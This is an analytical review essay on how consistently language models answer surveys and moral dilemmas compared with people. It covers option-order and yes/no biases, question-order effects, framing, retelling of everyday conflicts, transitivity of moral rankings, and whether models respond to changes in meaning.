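Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used the same survey to test how well models can imitate groups such as Germans, women or conservatives. They told Microsoft's small phi-3 model to answer as a member of one of these groups, and reversing the order of the options shifted its answers by about 0.20 on average. The average shift in Holbrook and colleagues' telephone polls was about 2 percentage points. The polls give only net shifts, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the difference is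 large, and it fits what Jung and colleagues found with small models.

Even a model that gave consistent answers to all these questionnaires might not act in line with its answers. Jung and colleagues also had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people of different races, and give advice about everyday dilemmas. Models with lower sexism and racism scores did not behave better, and often behaved worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that dwelt on warmth and generosity. These questionnaires predict people's behaviour to some extent, so consistent answers are weaker evidence of a value in a model than in a person.

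### Letters, first words and saturated probabilities

Some of this inconsistency comes from the multiple-choice format, where a preference for one letter can decide the answer. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tend to prefer whichever option is labeled A.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a 60% probability of answering yes. The log-odds of yes, which are the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, are then 0.4. Suppose also that labelling an answer A adds 1 to its log-odds. The model then answers yes 80% of the time when yes is labelled A (log-odds of yes of 1.4), but only 35% of the time when no is labelled A (log-odds of yes of −0.6).

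A tester who always lists yes first would think the model strongly favours yes. Keeping the same order also makes the model look more consistent across paraphrases, because its letter preference pushes every answer the same way. Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds gives 0.4 again, which is the model's real leaning. If the model has no leaning, the average is zero, or an even split.

That last case may be common. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites evidence that models' answers move towards an even split across the options once researchers correct for the options' order and labelling. Perhaps those models had no opinion on many of the questions, and the letters labelling the options produced what looked like one. Using the words "yes" and "no" instead doesn't solve this, because a model can be biased towards one of those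 words too.

Another error arises when researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model write its answer. Suppose a model nearly always begins with "I", as in "I don't have personal opinions, but...", and gives "I" a probability of 98%, A 1.5% and B 0.5%. A researcher who looks only at A and B will record a 75% preference for A, although the model rarely starts with either and its full reply might favour B or neither. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the first-word probabilities in fine-tuned models can favour a different answer from the one the model writes. Moore and colleagues checked that their models did answer with letters, and Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by using the written answers.

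Asking a model to write more can change its answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked three models questions about housing, requesting either a choice alone or a short explanation followed by a choice. Between 20.6% and 35.3% of the answers differed between the two formats. Each answer came from a fresh run at a temperature of 0.7, so some would have differed even without the explanation. People may also answer differently after writing down their reasons, so a fair test has to ask both models and people for explanations, or neither.

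Finally, Kang measured saturation in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small fine-tuned model from Alibaba, using 18 pairs of questions. He called a pair saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. To try to get more varied answers, he then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. He could only do this for eight pairs, and seven of them were still saturated.

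The letter probabilities reflected what the model would write. The model gave almost no probability to anything except the two permitted answers, and when Kang sampled its answers to two of the pairs, they matched the probabilities. But the probabilities contained very little information. A probability of 99.9% could come from a firm judgment, from fine-tuning that taught the model to give confident answers to everything, or from a preference for one of the letters. Kang thinks all three are possible.

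Saturation makes single questions misleading for comparing models with people. A change in the question might move the result for a divided group of people by 10 percentage points, but it will usually move a saturated model's result by nearly 0 or nearly 100. For the ten pairs that Kang took from real surveys, changing the question order moved the model's answer to each question by an average of 24 points across his two ways of labelling the options. In the Gallup polls that Wang and Busemeyer analysed, the shifts were between 3 and 13 points. This difference is weaker evidence that the model is more sensitive to order than it appears, because the poll figures too are net shifts, and individual people may have changed their answers far more often.

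### When the earlier question changes the answer

A better comparison would change the question order in the same way for people and models. Cai and colleagues used data from 843 Americans who said how much they supported affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile from it. Some people answered about the distant project first, and others about the near one. Eight models then answered the same questions while playing Democrats, Republicans and Independents who rented or owned their homes.

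Cai and colleagues mainly studied how much more homeowners objected to a nearby project than renters did. On a four-point scale, moving the project closer reduced owners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'. Of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this difference, at 0.242 points.

For people, the order of the questions changed the gap between owners and renters by only about 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it changed the gap by 0.367 points, more than the average gap itself. Since the design gave equal weight to both orders, the model's gap must have been about 0.06 when the near project came first and about 0.43 when the distant one did, so only the average resembles the human result.

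This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a model can be more sensitive to question order than people are, but it is only one result. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the model's shift was significantly larger than the human one, and they measured a gap between groups rather than how often anyone reversed an answer. The simulated people's answers also varied far too little, only about a tenth as much as real people's in a typical group.

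Kang tested whether a model obeys the rule that the answers to two questions differ equally often whichever question comes first, which fits human polls like the one about Clinton and Gore. He asked the first question and recorded the model's probability for each answer. He then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it, and asked the second question. He weighted the results by the first set of probabilities to calculate how often the two answers would differ, then repeated the process with the questions in reverse order.

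Five of the 18 pairs satisfied the rule to within two percentage points. In 11 of the other 13, the rates differed by at least 18 points. For several reasons, the test can't show that the model handles question order in a way people don't.

Saturation is the most obvious problem. If a model is almost certain of every answer, its two answers will differ either almost always or almost never. The rule will then either hold almost exactly or fail by a huge margin, and we could learn little from either result about how the model reached its answers. One pair of questions passed the test despite a large order effect, because the model's two answers matched in both orders. In one order it always said no to both questions, and in the other it said yes to both 39% of the time.

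Which letter labeled which answer also affected the results. Kang tried both ways of assigning A and B to the answers for 13 of the pairs, and in four of them, swapping the letters changed whether the model's answers followed the rule. With one assignment, the two answers to a pair of questions from 1997 differed 56 percentage points less often in the first question order than in the second. With the letters swapped, they differed 92 points more often in the first order, so the average of 18 points is far from both results.

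But comparing one model with a population would be a problem even with perfect measurements. Kang proves that a population obeys the rule if every person in it does, as long as the same mix of people answers in each order. A population can also obey the rule when individuals don't, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out. The polls therefore don't show that any individual obeys the rule, and a model that breaks it may be doing what many individuals do.

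In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied why a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. He wrote a yes or no into the conversation as the model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Some of the questions were value judgments or close to them, such as whether most politicians are honest. The study covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open models.

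Armstrong found that a yes and a no shifted the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, along much the same direction whatever the topic. When he removed that direction, at least 83% of the question-order effect disappeared in every model. In most of the fine-tuned models, a version of this procedure barely harmed the model's general ability to predict text, although in two models it changed the answers to questions asked on their own. So this kind of question-order effect may be fairly easy to remove from a model, which nobody can do with a person.

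The same shift had different effects in different models. In three base models, pushing the internal state towards yes made the next answer less likely to be yes for at most 21% of questions. In the fine-tuned versions of those models, the figure was between 14% and 49%. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it was 96%. Changing only that model's general instructions could also reverse how it used its earlier answer.

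Kang tested that model, which may also explain why his results changed so much when he asked it to act as a survey respondent. For one pair of questions from 1979, the difference between the two orders rose from 1 percentage point to 100. His results could be quite different with another model, so they are a poor guide to how language models in general respond to question order.

Armstrong had no human participants, and his method has no close equivalent for people. He sometimes made the model appear to have given an answer it would never have chosen. A survey researcher can't do this to a person, who would remember not giving that answer.

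The three studies that compared people and models side by side also used fairly old models, none released in 2026. Moore and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, Cai and colleagues tested none newer than early 2025, and the newest in Jung and colleagues' study was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models had the worst results when options were reversed, so today's largest models may do better, but that is only a guess until people and current models are given the same test.

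## Giving models and people the same moral dilemmas

Many moral dilemmas offer a choice between acting and leaving things as they are. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave such dilemmas to people and models. In their first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered the same 22 questions. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. None of them is a reasoning model.

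Thirteen of the questions were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They favoured it even when acting broke no rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain this preference. The models sometimes advised a person and sometimes answered as participants. Dolan reports the same pattern across different ways of prompting, so an adviser's caution about recommending drastic steps doesn't seem to explain it either.

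The other nine questions, such as whether to save water during a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people on these, but that may reflect the same preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none, as with staying in a hated job that helps many people.

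### Which action "yes" stands for

Suppose someone is in an important meeting when a roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" may favour inaction or just the word "no". Asking "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" distinguishes the two, because "no" now means leaving to help.

Let a be the share of yes answers to the question about leaving, and b the share of yes answers to the question about staying. Support for leaving is a under the first wording and 1 − b under the second. The average, (a + 1 − b)/2, is the support for leaving once the effect of the word cancels out. The difference, 1 − a − b, is the preference for "no". Three invented respondents show how this works:

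| Respondent | Yes to "Do you leave?" | Yes to "Do you stay?" | Average support for leaving | Preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours inaction | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 points |
| Favours "no" | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40 points |
| Favours both | 10% | 60% | 25% | 30 points |

If a model favours staying much more than people do in the same dilemmas, it probably gives more weight to inaction than they do, since both have the same reasons to stay. Low support for leaving doesn't prove an omission bias on its own, because staying might be the better choice. The comparison also doesn't show whether the people or the model gave inaction the right weight.

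In the second study, 474 people and the models answered reworded versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice depended on how the question was worded. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants in this study and identifies GPT-4o as an exception that did not tend to answer "no".

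The third study gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Some questions were about doing something and others about not doing it. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two kinds of question, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o was one of the four models, so its lack of yes–no bias may not extend to everyday dilemmas.

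These gaps are a fair way to compare bias in one direction, but they don't show who flips more often, because people's flip rate could be far above 4.6%. Rehren's participants reversed about 14% of their judgments even when the wording stayed the same. A model with a gap of 33.7 points must flip at least 33.7% of the time, which is probably more than people would, but a model with a gap of 9.8 points might flip no more often than they do. So the study is strong evidence that these models leaned towards "no" in a way that people don't, and weaker evidence that every one of them was less consistent than people.

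To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version with extra training on data from psychology experiments.

Centaur's result suggests that further training doesn't produce the biases by itself, and that the training data matters. But Centaur was trained to imitate people in experiments, so we would expect it to answer more like them. The base model may have looked unbiased partly because it had little leaning either way. The evidence is also only suggestive because all three versions belong to one family, and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" come from fine-tuning for chatbots.

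Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's replies, which developers commonly use in fine-tuning, are not enough to detect these biases. This seems right, because a rater who reads one cautious reply at a time may approve of each without seeing that two of them recommend opposite things.

### Words, positions and verdicts

The lean towards "no" also appeared in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. But this preference could come from the word itself, its position in the list of options, or a tendency to reject claims. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive even to a change between neutral labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

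Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He ran 1.35 million trials, each presenting a dilemma to a model in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. He asked either whether the model approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it, and he varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. On his scale, a model that always answers "no" scores −1, one that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that gives opposite answers to the two questions scores 0.

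Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position as the last option, so the score must have been −0.49 when "no" came first. Averaging the two scores cancels the effect of position and leaves −0.70, the effect of the word. Half the difference between them is −0.21, the effect of position.

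"Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, though. Someone who neither approves of an act nor opposes it can honestly answer "no" to both questions, so neutrality could explain part of the −0.70. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Huang had the models rate the same courses of action on numerical scales, their ratings ranged from strong support to strong rejection, so they were not neutral about most of the dilemmas. Neutrality also can't explain why the order of the two words mattered.

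To isolate the third influence, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. Some models still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. For GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, this tendency was +0.42, although its score on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" offset the tendency to affirm. A test like the one Cheung and colleagues used would therefore have found almost no bias in this model. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to affirm, so the tendency to answer "no" found in 2024 models is not general among 2026 models.

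Reasoning before answering reduced some of these effects. Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest setting. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with some reasoning, then fell to 0.11 with more. A model set to reason a little may not reason at all; at the low setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

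A small bias can also mean that the dilemmas were easy for the model. Huang assumes that the wording shifts the model's underlying stance up or down by a fixed amount. The formula divides the shifted stance by a number that is smaller for more decisive models, then uses the logistic function to convert the result into a probability of endorsing the action. Suppose the shift is 0.2 and the divisor is 0.1. If the stance is 0.5, clearly in favour, the probabilities under the two wordings are about 99.9% and 95.3%, a difference of about 5 points. If the stance is 0, or neutral, they are about 88% and 12%, a difference of 76 points.

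By this method, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off really was resistant to the wording, because it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and the wording still barely affected its answers. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning also had small biases, but it was so decisive that the test showed little about how easily the wording might sway it on a harder question. Comparisons with people have the same problem, because dilemmas that divide people but not models will make the models look steadier than they are.

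Evidence also suggests that models have fairly stable leanings even when their yes-or-no answers are unstable. Across 24 ways of asking for a numerical rating, the typical spread in a model's stance was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the model and its settings. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, the results correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87. So a model that answers "no" to two opposite questions may still have a leaning that shows up in another format.

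Huang reports how often people chose each action in earlier research, but has no data on whether swapping the words or their order would change people's choices. The closest human figure is the 4.6 points from Cheung and colleagues, which comes from different dilemmas and combines the influences that Huang separated.

### Gains and losses

In the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in every run for gains and in 38% of runs for losses. If we pair a run from the gain version with one from the loss version, the answers are opposite 62% of the time, and the excess flip rate is at least 38 points. It would be higher if, for losses, GPT-4.1 always chose the certain option in some scenarios and never in the others.

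GPT-4.1's 62% is within the range for people in the original 1981 disease experiment, whose results imply that at least 50% of them, and possibly as many as 94%, would have answered differently under the other wording. If the much smaller average effect that McDonald and colleagues calculated is the better guide, GPT-4.1 is probably more sensitive to wording than people are, but its result on one family of scenarios isn't enough to be sure.

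Chandramouli and Gernand's students provide a direct but flawed human comparison, as explained earlier. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Llama 4 Maverick is a reasoning model. Framing did not affect the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, perhaps because a model that works through the problem can subtract 200 survivors from 600 people and see that 400 die. A model can't use arithmetic this way to compare two wordings of an ordinary quarrel.

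### Retelling everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another model to rewrite Reddit quarrels and collected 129,156 judgments of the rewritten versions from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or give no verdict. Sentences meant to influence the verdict, such as a claim that everyone agreed with the narrator, flipped 10.8% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits.

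Changing the point of view had the largest effect of any rewriting. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's usual language flipped 21.3%. The models differed here too:

| Model | Trivial edits | New point of view | Disagreement among three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
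| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Some flips, such as a move from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault," still clear the narrator. Across all the rewritings, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. If we counted only these flips, GPT-4.1 would look considerably more consistent and the gap between the two models would widen.

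In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her very anxious, and he asks whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the post was rewritten to end with him saying that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. His confidence is weak evidence about what he did, but it could reasonably affect how a reader judges his attitude. So the case is a poor example of pure inconsistency, though the change still seems disproportionate.

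The format of the task seems to matter more than the story. Asking for an explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Removing the instructions and the list of verdicts flipped 55%, based on a model's classification of the free-form replies. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice, and 21% of replies to the original stories contained no verdict. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first.

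However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison between format and content is not quite fair, because they tested the formats on a smaller sample with a larger share of stories whose verdicts flip easily. That sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, based on GPT-4.1's first answers. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. Verdicts that blamed both people or neither flipped 2.7 times as often, on average, as verdicts that blamed one person. The smaller sample would therefore have produced a higher rate of flips whatever the researchers changed. Even when nothing changed, the models probably flipped more often on this sample than the figures from the full collection suggest.

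When a model's verdict varied across repeated runs of the same story, it was also more likely to flip when the story was rewritten. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, while its results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower figures are safer because they come from a calculation that measured variation without the run used as the baseline for counting flips.

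We would expect some correlation even if rewriting had no effect, because a verdict that varies between identical runs will sometimes differ after an edit too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured variation by entropy, on a scale where 0 means every run agrees and 1 means all five verdicts are equally common. With two competing verdicts, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, so two runs with no edit would disagree about 45% of the time. The fitted curves predict flips in 35% to 55% of cases after an edit, so rewriting may add little or no variation on these stories.

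The stories with steadier verdicts are more informative. A score of 0.05 means the model gives the same verdict more than 98% of the time, so two identical runs should disagree about 3% of the time. The curves predict that rewriting the story flips the verdict in 15% to 25% of cases. These figures are rough because 14 runs can't distinguish a verdict that is 98% stable from one that is 95% stable. But they suggest that rewriting changes some verdicts that look firm when the same story is repeated, so a tester can't find all the fragile judgments by asking the same question many times.

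Four reasoning models did only slightly better. They changed their verdicts in 19.4% of cases on the smaller sample, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three formats, their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Models probably recheck most on stories that are hard to judge, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes a verdict worse. A better test would give one model the same stories with reasoning on and off, as Huang did with his dilemmas.

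Reddit users judged the original posts but not the rewritten ones, so no human figures exist for the same changes. People might also react to a new point of view, as participants did in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues when the traveller was "Jim" instead of "you". Until people judge both versions of these quarrels, the 24.3% average for a change of viewpoint can't show that models are less consistent than people.

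### Asking the same model days later

In the closest equivalent to a human retest, Himmelreich put the same trolley question to GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. If we count every other reply as "not yes", a run from the first date and a run from the second differ 35.6% of the time. Two runs from the same date differ 33% of the time on average, so the change in the model or its software adds less than 3 points.

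People reversed about 14% of their judgments over a similar interval, not counting moves to or from a neutral answer. On the question that GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of runs, it answered no in about 17% and refused or gave an unclear answer in the rest. Two runs would therefore give one yes and one no only about 5% of the time. Whether GPT-4o seems more or less consistent than people depends on how we count the refusals.

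This evidence covers only one dilemma and one model, GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning. Huang also reports that behaviour changed under an unchanged model name, so using the same version number doesn't guarantee that a retest uses the same model. A better study would repeat a full set of dilemmas over several weeks and record refusals separately. It would also run each dilemma several times on each date to distinguish ordinary variation from change over time.

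### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral choices are transitive. In their example, striking military target A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy an important religious site. A model that judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A may give a sensible reason for each judgment, but no ranking of the three strikes fits all three judgments.

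The researchers gave five models short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model chose which of two wrongs was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each set twice, with the order of the options reversed. This produced 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

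Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each choice from the language model's first token and compared each set of probabilities with three models of choice. The weak utility model allows one ranking and requires the language model to favour the higher-ranked wrong in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. The high certainty model raises this minimum to 90%. The general random utility model allows several rankings, and assumes that a respondent draws one at random for each choice and follows it exactly.

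A set of choices can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting any single one. Suppose a respondent ranks three options from worst to best, using the ranking (x, y, z) 40% of the time and the rankings (y, z, x), (z, x, y) and (z, y, x) 20% of the time each. She then judges x worse than y in 60% of choices, y worse than z in 60%, and z worse than x in 60%. Her most common answers form a cycle, although each answer comes from a consistent ranking.

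Choices can also fit a single ranking under the weak utility model without fitting a mixture of rankings. One example is a respondent who always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, but is evenly split between x and z. Her choices can't come from a mixture, because every ranking she could have drawn would put x as worse than z. Among other things, the test for a mixture requires that P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) never exceed 1, where P(x, y) is the probability of judging x worse than y. Here it is 1.5.

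Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking under the weak utility model, but only 8 did so at 90% certainty. Thirteen sets fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking, 6 of them at 90% certainty. DeepSeek V3.2 had 9 sets that fitted a single ranking, but none at 90% certainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no sets that fitted a single ranking at 90% certainty and none that fitted a mixture.

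These results are far better than chance. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a complete ranking, so a respondent answering at random would produce one about once in 416 sets. But a ranking doesn't have to come from moral judgment. If the pairs always list the principles in the same order, a model that chose the first option every time would produce a complete ranking, and the opposite ranking when the options were swapped.

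In its fourth set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst wrong when the options were in one order, and second from last when they were reversed. Between the two rankings, 18 of the 21 pairs changed direction, and in each of those the model favoured the same position both times, whichever wrong was there.

Across the five models, the ranking or the particular violations of transitivity differed between a set and its reversed version in 26 of 30 comparisons. A single changed pair is enough to count as a difference, so even a low rate of change produces a high total. If each of the 21 pairs had an independent 9% chance of changing, about 26 of the 30 comparisons would differ. People changed 14% of their choices between two attempts at Rehren's dilemmas, and at that rate their results would differ in about 96% of comparisons.

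Some of the changes in people's answers would be random, though, while first-token probabilities have no random variation. A fair comparison would need enough answers from each person to find their usual choice for each pair in each order. The 26 of 30 result is good evidence that order affects the models, but it doesn't show that order affects them more than it affects people.

For the human comparison on transitivity, Wasson and colleagues rely on a study by Regenwetter and colleagues, which used the same kind of moral trade-offs and found that people's choices were transitive. But researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from many answers, and they commonly pool answers to different questions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four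 ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad, as most people in the human study did.

Averaging can create a ranking that none of the separate sets contains. The following probabilities are invented, with each number giving the chance that the model judges the first option worse:

| Set | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 80% | 40% | Circle |
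| Second | 40% | 40% | 90% | Circle |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 65% | Ranking: x, y, z |

The two circles run in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels their weakest links. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards 50%. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds fit some mixture of rankings, which helps explain how Gemini's averaged choices could fit a mixture when none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any separate set.

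Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact. But when political scientists found that people's views looked more stable after averaging their answers to related questions, they took this as a sign that the single answers were noisy. Either reading is possible here. Averaging across the two orders seems legitimate, since it removes a preference for one position, but averaging across sets mixes different wrongs. A respondent can sensibly judge one act of disloyalty worse than one injury, and a different injury worse than a different act of disloyalty. Because the researchers averaged over both at once, we can't tell how much of the tidy ranking came from removing a bias and how much from mixing separate questions.

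The averaged ranking may reflect how severe the individual acts were rather than any general principle. In every set, human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than the violations of loyalty. A model with no general view about care or loyalty would tend to put them in the same order just by judging how bad each act was.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of rankings predicts models' choices better than a single ranking, while only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' sets fitted a mixture exactly. Both results can be right, because a mixture may predict choices better without fitting them exactly. The models in the 2026 study made choices on four subjects, including whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The study also varied the wording and the order of the options, and a model whose ranking changed with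 either would look like a respondent with several rankings.

All five models in the transitivity study answered with reasoning switched off, because the method can't recover answer probabilities once a model has deliberated. To test reasoning models, researchers would have to collect many full answers to each pair. They could then average over the two orders separately for each set and see whether a ranking remains.

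## Checking that a model still responds to differences that matter

A model that answered "no" to every moral question would look more consistent than any person, even though nothing in the questions affected its answers. As long as "no" always stood for the same choice, its flip rate would be zero whether a tester changed the wording, the order of the questions or the facts of the case.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, define moral competence as producing appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. To look for this, a tester has to make two kinds of change to the same question. Some changes should leave the answer alone, such as relabelling the options, as Oh and Demberg did. Others should move it, such as saying that the prisoners someone is campaigning to free were rightly convicted.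 There are four possible outcomes:

| | Answer moves when a relevant fact changes | Answer stays when a relevant fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays when an irrelevant detail changes | Responds to what matters | Rigid, and may give one answer to everything |
| Answer moves when an irrelevant detail changes | Reacts to almost any change | Reacts to the wrong things |

Averaging the results for irrelevant and relevant changes into one score would hide whether a model can tell them apart. A model that never changes its answer passes on every irrelevant change and fails on every relevant one, and a model that always changes its answer does the reverse, so both would score 50%. It is better to ask each question in three versions (the original, one with an irrelevant change and one with a relevant change) and count a pass only if the answer stays the same after the irrelevant change and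 differs after the relevant one. Both of those models then score zero, while a respondent who tosses a coin for each answer passes 25% of the time.

The relevant change has to be strong enough to decide the answer, because someone can take a new fact seriously without reversing her judgment. With a rating scale, the tester can also count smaller shifts in the direction the new fact supports.

### Testing only for stability

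*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models only on irrelevant changes. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions: a short emotional story placed before the case, irrelevant details inserted into it, or an unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists kept much the same meaning, according to an automatic measure of text similarity.

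This is encouraging, but a model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would also score perfectly. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people, published between 2023 and 2025, to show that models find the right features when nothing distracts them, but those comparisons may not cover the same models. A more direct check is to compare the lists for different cases, which should be much less alike than the lists for two versions of one case.

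### Small edits that change the meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports a test of relevant changes. Sarah Schröder and colleagues took 30 descriptions of good or bad acts from earlier psychology studies and altered a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. These are some of the average ratings, with the original act first:

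| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Always paying off debts before buying things for oneself, or before buying food for one's children | 2.56 and −0.32 | 3.70 and 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him, or to shave him | −2.94 and 0.48 | −3.90 and −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win, or running on the course in order to win | −2.51 and 1.22 | −3.80 and −3.90 |
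| Setting traps to kill stray cats, or to kill rats | −2.78 and 1.24 | −3.96 and −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini condemned running a marathon to win as strongly as cheating in one. Across the 30 acts, the average rating changed by 2.20 points for people, 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

People's average crossed the neutral point for 8 of the 30 acts, sometimes barely, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. A tester who counted only reversals and missed the change in meaning would have called GPT-4o-mini perfectly consistent.

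The human figures compare different groups, but each group had nearly 190 people, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Chance therefore can't explain a typical change of 2.20. The 374 participants came from an online recruitment platform, and Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on such platforms may be inauthentic or fraudulent. But the participants probably didn't get help from AI, because that would presumably have made their answers more like the models' answers.

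People gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, which suggests that some of them also misread "into" as "across", the word in the original. Other altered acts were odd, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a rating near zero may mean the reader was puzzled. So the 2.20-point change in human ratings reflects confusion as well as moral judgment, and a model shouldn't have to match it exactly.

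### Whether the models were recalling answers

The original acts came from published studies, so the models' training data may have included them, perhaps along with people's ratings. A model that had memorized the usual judgment of a sentence might repeat it after one word had changed. Schröder and colleagues offer the broader explanation that models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning.

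A tester could distinguish the two explanations by writing new acts and altering them in the same way. If recall causes the errors, the models should respond properly to changes in sentences they have never seen, but if they judge by surface resemblance, they should miss those changes too.

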